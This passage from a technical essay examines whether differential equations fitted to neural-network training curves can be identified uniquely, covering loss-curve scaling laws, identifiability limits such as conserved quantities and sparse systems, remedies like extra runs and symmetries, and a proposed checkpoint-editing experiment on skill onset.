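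Luo and colleagues also used the law to search for the learning-rate schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, and trained models with it. The schedule held the learning rate steady for most of the run before lowering it toward zero, a shape that did not appear in the fitting data. Across several model sizes, it gave a loss more than 0.02 lower than the standard smooth decline did, a difference about twenty times the variation between seeds.

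At a constant learning rate, the law corresponds to a one-variable ODE in which dy/dS is proportional to −y^(1 + 1/α), where y is the loss minus L₀. Once the learning rate changes, the current loss and learning rate no longer determine the later loss, because the network may still be responding to earlier learning-rate cuts. If one extra variable could track this response, the benefit of a cut would normally approach its final value exponentially. The researchers found that an exponential missed the slow, continuing improvement late in training. An equivalent set of ODEs would therefore probably need many variables, even though the formula has only seven constants.

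Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, derive the effect of the learning rate from the noise in small-batch training. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, noise keeps pushing the weight away from its best value while the gradient pulls it back. The weight's variance settles at ηs²/(2h), where η is the learning rate and s² is the variance of the gradient noise. The average extra loss is h/2 times this variance, or ηs²/4. The curvature cancels, so the same formula can cover many weights at once.

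To compare two schedules at the same gradient-flow time, they use

new loss ≈ old loss + c(η′ − η)N′

where η and η′ are the old and new learning rates, and N′ is the total gradient noise under the new schedule. The calculation above gives c = 0.25. The best fit to small transformers that predict pieces of images was c = 0.21, and this one value worked across several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. Qiu and colleagues show close agreement between the curves but give no overall error. The formula also depends on the noise under the new schedule, so someone has to train at least one model with that schedule before using it.

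The same paper found that loss curves from transformers of different sizes fall almost exactly on top of each other after rescaling. The transformers had about 10 to 80 million parameters, and each trained for the length that makes best use of its compute. The researchers subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from each curve, divided the result by its value at the end of the run, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. When the learning rate declined to zero, curves from different sizes differed by less than the variation between random seeds for as much as the last half of training.

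A simple formula explains this collapse at a constant learning rate. Suppose the remaining loss is t^(−μ) + n^(−ν), where t is the training length and n is the number of parameters. Making the best use of compute keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio r = ν/μ. After a fraction x of the run, the remaining loss relative to its final value is then

(r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and n has disappeared.

Plotting a run this way requires its final loss, so the collapse can't forecast that loss by itself. But someone could use small models to find the shared curve, then use the curve to estimate a larger run's final loss. If the small models' remaining loss at the halfway point is 1.3 times its final value, a large run with 0.39 remaining at halfway should finish with about 0.30. The forecast's accuracy would depend on the estimate of the lowest achievable loss. Qiu and colleagues instead use the collapse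 to detect mistakes in scaling. When they lengthened training too quickly as models grew, the curves separated clearly, even though the final losses were only slightly worse. They describe their experiments as a small-scale proof of concept.

These loss forecasts are more precise than anything Reflection has reported for behaviors, but they can't replace behavior forecasts. Loss is an average over all kinds of predictions, so the abrupt onset of one skill barely affects it. For example, the loss forecasts would have been nearly the same for the Pythia models of equal size that ended with similar losses but different skills.

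## What trajectories cannot determine about the equation

Some questions about an equation would stay open even with perfect data, though better measurements would solve most of the noise problems in regression. An equation is identifiable from a set of data if it is the only candidate that fits the data exactly. A planet on a circular orbit shows how identifiability can fail. Gravity weakens with distance and the pull of a spring grows with it, but the distance never changes on a circular orbit, so a suitable spring would pull exactly as hard as gravity does. Gallo and colleagues give these as two laws that no method can distinguish using the observed motion alone.

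### A single rising curve

Any smooth curve x(t) whose slope is always positive satisfies some one-variable autonomous equation exactly. The proof takes two lines:

1. The curve takes each value of x only once, so time is a function of x, t = T(x).
2. Let f(x) be the slope of the curve at time T(x). Then dx/dt = f(x) at every moment.

An exact fit to one training run is not evidence for a law, because some equation always fits. Suppose accuracy follows x = (t/1000)² from step 100 to step 1,000. One equation that fits this curve is dx/dt = 0.002√x, where the rate of improvement depends only on accuracy. Another is dx/dt = 0.000002t, where the rate depends only on the time elapsed, as it might while a schedule steadily raises the learning rate from zero. If a researcher returns to the checkpoint at 25% accuracy and restarts the schedule from zero, the first equation predicts 100% accuracy after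 another 500 steps, and the second predicts it after 866.

A specific short formula, such as the logistic equation, can fail to fit, so a good fit gives some information about the curve's shape. But it doesn't test closure, the assumption that x alone determines how x changes next.

A curve that rises and later falls needs a second variable. Two rising runs can also rule out a one-variable equation. If dx/dt = f(x) holds for every run, then wherever two rising runs cover the same values, they trace the same curve, shifted in time. The two copies of the two-weight network don't, because both start at an output of 1 but rise from there at speeds of 2 and 4.25. Training one more seed is therefore a better test of whether x alone determines its rate of change than saving more checkpoints from the first.

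### Observables that move together

With two observables, a single run traces a line through a plane and leaves the rest of the plane unexplored. Suppose two error rates, x and y, both fall as e^(−t). The equations dx/dt = −x and dx/dt = −y fit equally well, and so does

dx/dt = −x + k(y − x)

for any k, because y − x is always zero. The choice of k matters as soon as something pushes x away from y. If dy/dt = −y, the gap between them changes at −(1 + k) times its own size. It closes when k is 1 and grows when k is −2, although the original run is the same in both cases.

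Gallo and colleagues recommend computing the moment matrix as a check before any regression. Each entry is the product of two candidate terms, averaged over the readings. For x and y above, all four entries equal m, so the eigenvalues are 2m and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to x − y, and adding any multiple of this combination to an equation doesn't change its fit to the readings. More checkpoints from the same run won't make that eigenvalue positive. If the smallest eigenvalue is positive but tiny, the candidates can be separated, but this may take a great many readings.

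An equation can predict held-out data well even when its terms are wrong. Gallo and colleagues gave SINDy data from a small repeating cycle in their atmospheric model, along with a library of candidate terms that included none of the true ones. The resulting equation still predicted held-out data perfectly on two of five trajectories. On data from a resting state, SINDy scored zero even when its library contained only the true terms.

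Stanhope (2016), in *Parameter estimation for dynamical systems*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for one perfect run to identify a linear system, including one that depends only on the geometry of the run. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, restate two theorems that Stanhope and co-authors published in 2014. One shows that a run identifies the system unless it stays inside a smaller subspace that the dynamics never leave, such as the line x = y. The other describes systems that no single run can identify. The example above is one of them if x and y decay independently at the same rate, because their ratio then never changes. Starting at x = 1 and y = 2 only changes the free combination from y − x to y − 2x.

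Systems that no single run can identify are rare if every variable affects every other. Casolo and colleagues show that they are common among sparse systems, in which most variables don't interact. They set each entry of a system's matrix to zero with some probability and drew the other entries at random. For 10 variables, the chance that no single run identifies the system is at least about 91% when that probability is 90%. When it is 50%, their lower bound on the chance is negligible. As the number of variables n grows, the transition from rare to common happens where a fraction 1 − ln(n)/n of the entries are zero, which is about 92% for 50 variables.

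The bound comes from variables that never change. If two observables stay constant throughout a run, some combination of them is always zero, so a researcher can add any multiple of it to any equation without changing its predictions for that run. Two skills stuck on a plateau would create the same ambiguity.

Casolo and colleagues then fitted sparse systems with SINDy and with neural ODEs, and kept only the estimates that reproduced the curves well. In general, the sparser the true system, the more often these estimates had zeros in the wrong places. SINDy assumes a sparse equation, yet sparsity makes it more likely that several equations fit.

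The simplest equation that fits the data can still be the wrong one. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022) gives the example of a solitary wave that satisfies both the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a nonlinear model of shallow water, and a much simpler equation for anything that moves at constant speed without changing shape. An algorithm that prefers short equations would choose the simpler one even if the wave was in water. Observing a second wave of a different height would distinguish the two, because taller waves travel faster in shallow water, while the simpler equation gives every wave the same speed.

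Conserved quantities cause a similar ambiguity. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* that if a system conserves some quantity, no single run can determine its equation, even if the equation is known to be analytic (roughly, to have a power series around every point). The two-weight network conserves a² − w². When it starts at a = 2 and w = ½, this quantity stays at 3.75, so adding any multiple of a² − w² − 3.75 to the equation for either weight leaves the run unchanged.

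The same paper proves that, if the equation could be any continuous function, a single run identifies it only if the run comes arbitrarily close to every possible state. Chaotic systems can do this, but a training run with several variables cannot if it settles down. Shumaylov and colleagues conclude that discovering the equation essentially requires chaos unless the researcher has prior knowledge or many more runs. Gallo and colleagues recovered the equations of a large repeating cycle, which is not chaotic, by using a fixed library of terms as prior knowledge.

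### Values the run has not reached

In one variable, a rising curve determines f at every value it has passed through, but not beyond. Perfect data from a run that has climbed from 0.1% to 5% fit both a skill that goes on to 100% and one that levels off at 6%. Morina and Holler (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, prove a related result for partial differential equations. The model they learn reproduces the true dynamics along the states in the data, but elsewhere its behavior depends on the regularization, the rule that picks one model among those that fit.

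Assuming a logistic curve fills the gap in principle, but helps little in practice. With a ceiling K, the equation is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), and from a very small start its solution is

1/x = 1/E + 1/K

where E is the exponential curve that x would follow without a ceiling. While E is far below K, the term 1/K hardly matters. The table compares four curves with the same tiny starting value and r = 0.01 per step:

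| Ceiling | Accuracy now | Accuracy 500 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 47.0% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 88.7% |
| None | 5.3% | 781% (impossible) |

If the curve is known to be logistic, perfect readings from any stretch of it are enough to calculate its ceiling, K. But on a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the scores predicted with a ceiling of 100% and with no ceiling. Distinguishing a 50% ceiling from a 100% one by two standard errors would require about 34,000 questions, even if the researcher knew the starting value and growth rate exactly. When those are unknown, slightly slower growth can look like a lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting their reward forecasts after about 90% of the gain had occurred.

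Runs with one outcome may also give little information about other outcomes. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied systems that settle into different long-term behaviors depending on where they start. One was a Duffing oscillator with two stable resting states. They trained three kinds of model on four trajectories that all started in the basin of one resting state. The models reproduced the behavior in that basin but failed in the other, and more data from the first basin did not help.

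Göring and colleagues prove that data from one basin cannot determine the equation elsewhere if the model is sufficiently flexible, because infinitely many equations match that basin perfectly and are wrong outside it. SINDy did recover the second basin from data on the first when its library of candidate terms contained the cubic term in the true equation. Without that term, its equation worked only near the data. Even a correct library is not always enough. In another system, which has two cycles, SINDy found the right equation from the inner cycle but not from the outer one, whose points satisfy an algebraic equation that makes some of the candidate terms redundant.

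Training runs that learn a skill and runs that never learn it could be in different basins of attraction. The RL perceptron, for example, has two stable states when the penalty for failure is large. A researcher who fits an equation only to successful runs has no data on whether a boundary between basins exists or where it lies.

### Several equations for the same process

Even someone who knows a process completely can write different equations for it, depending on the observable they choose. Switching from accuracy to log-odds, for instance, turns a logistic curve into a straight line. Any rising curve becomes a straight line if its value x is replaced with y, the time the curve takes to reach x, because then dy/dt = 1. A researcher who chooses the observable after seeing the curve can therefore turn it into any other rising curve. Different published equations may describe the same process,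 and matching equations for differently defined observables are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

The form of the equation also depends on how time is measured. In an idealized run with learning rate η(t), a skill might follow dx/dt = η(t)g(x), which is not autonomous. If time is instead measured by S, the sum of the learning rates so far, the same run follows dx/dS = g(x), which no longer contains the schedule. This change of variable does not account for every effect of a real schedule, such as the extra fall in loss after a learning-rate cut.

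The S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reward satisfies dx/dC = (B/C)x(1 − x), where x is the share of the eventual gain, C is compute and B sets the steepness. Solving for C and substituting gives an equation for the same curve in which the current amount of compute no longer appears:

dx/dC = (B/C_mid) x^(1 − 1/B) (1 − x)^(1 + 1/B)

Here C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has occurred. The two equations make the same predictions for the original run but different ones for any run that reaches the same x after a different amount of compute.

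When an algorithm learns the observables as well as the equation, repeated runs can give different answers. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) combined SINDy with an autoencoder and applied it to data generated from the Lorenz system. The resulting equations looked wrong, but a change of variables gave them the same terms as the original. On simulated video of a pendulum, five of ten training runs found the correct equation.

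The equation is even less certain when some variables are hidden. *Discovering Governing Equations from Partial Measurements with Deep Delay Autoencoders* (2022) gave a network the history of only one of the three Lorenz variables. The network found a system with six terms, four of them nonlinear, while the original has seven terms, two of them nonlinear. Runs that started from other random coefficients did not always produce a model with the Lorenz system's butterfly shape.

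A hidden variable's starting value also acts as an extra unknown constant, as *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* points out. In the two-weight network, the conserved difference c = a² − w² is such a constant for anyone who measures only the output. A researcher who knows the network's one-variable equation can calculate c² from the speed at a single output. The sign of c remains unknown, so the output doesn't show which weight is larger in magnitude. A researcher who doesn't know the form of the equation could fit the same rising curve with no hidden constant. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (2024) finds more generally that the constants of an ODE are identifiable when its form is known, but in general not when the form is unknown.

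### What restores a unique answer

The most direct remedy is to run the system from more starting points. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) cites a proof by Stanhope and colleagues that every linear system is identifiable if runs from all starting points are available. In the example with x = y, one extra run from x = 1 and y = 0 is enough to identify the system. More seeds do not help if x and y start in the same ratio in every seed and decay at the same rate.

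*Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) measures the distance between two ODEs by the worst-case separation between their solutions over a set of starting conditions. This suggests starting the next run from the condition where the remaining candidate equations' solutions differ most.

Most of the exact results assume linear equations, and many assume a continuous record of the trajectory. *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* (2022) extends the conditions for identifying an equation from a single run to measurements at discrete times, such as checkpoints. In *Parameter identification from single trajectory data* (2022), Duan, Rubin and Swigon found numerically that several features of the linear theory also hold for the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, which is nonlinear but, like the equations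 SINDy fits, linear in its unknown constants.

Varying the hyperparameters shows which constants depend on the training setup. With a weight decay of d = 0.5, the output of the balanced two-weight network levels off at 1.5. That run alone is consistent with a ceiling of 1.5, 2 − d or 3d. A second run with d = 1 levels off at 1, which matches only 2 − d of these three.

Changing something in the middle of a run can also help if it moves the observables apart. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) analyzes linear systems with an input that the experimenter controls. If the system has n variables and the starting state and input together reach only k dimensions, then n(n − k) numbers in the system's matrix remain free. When x = y, n is 2 and k is 1, so one constant remains free in each equation. An input that pushes x and y equally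 keeps them equal, so the same constants remain free. An input that pushes only x lets the system reach the whole plane, and if that input varies enough over time, the experiment determines the whole system.

By the same logic, changing the learning rate may be less informative than editing the network directly, as Truong, Doan and colleagues did when they rescaled the weights before grokking.

Known symmetries reduce the number of candidate equations without new data. *Symmetry-Informed Governing Equation Discovery* (Yang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a damped oscillator whose equations stay the same under rotation. With six candidate terms in each of two equations, SINDy had 12 coefficients to fit, and the symmetry reduced them to two. At a noise level of 20%, the share of attempts that found exactly the right terms rose from 15% to 90%.

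Training has symmetries too. If two parity tasks have the same frequency and difficulty, swapping their names should not change the equations. With the same six terms, this reduces the number of coefficients from 12 to six, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. For example, the equation dx/dt = −x + k(y − x) and its mirror image for y respect the symmetry for every k. If the two skills stay exactly equal throughout the run, y − x is always zero, so the trajectory can't determine k.

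### An experiment on the onset of a skill

Suppose x is the probability that a language model gives to the right token in a copying test, and y is the strength of the attention pattern that copying needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. One candidate is a one-variable equation, dx/dt = f(x). The other makes growth in the skill depend on the pattern:

dy/dt = 0.01 y(1 − y),  dx/dt = 0.1 y x(1 − x)

If x starts at 0.1% and y at 0.0001, the two-variable equation predicts that x will reach 50% at about step 921. Both x and y rise throughout, so y is a function of x during this run, and a one-variable equation with a suitable f reproduces x exactly. Checkpoints from this run therefore cannot distinguish the two equations, however many are taken.

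Editing copies of one checkpoint can. At step 500, x is still only 0.12% and y is 0.015. The researchers could raise x to 1% in one copy by briefly training only the layers after the attention heads. In another copy, they could raise y to 0.5 by training the heads to attend to the right positions. The table gives the number of further steps until x reaches 50%:

| Edit at step 500 | One-variable equation | Two-variable equation |
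|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 421 |
| Raise the skill to 1% | 134 | 371 |
| Raise the pattern to 0.5 | 421 | 108 |

The researchers would fit both equations to the unedited copy and record these predictions before training the others. All copies should receive the same data in the same order, so that differences in timing come from the edits. An extra copy with a random weight change of similar size would show how much any edit disturbs training. Repeating the experiment from several seeds would show whether the result depends on one unusual run.

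Raising y without changing x may be difficult. In Pythia, replacing attention patterns just before the onset raised the skill immediately. The researchers should therefore remeasure both observables after each edit and recalculate the predictions from the new values. They should also keep measuring y as training continues, because the optimizer might undo the edit, as it did with the weight norm. If neither equation predicts the new onsets, x and y probably don't form a closed system, and the next step would be to look for a third variable.
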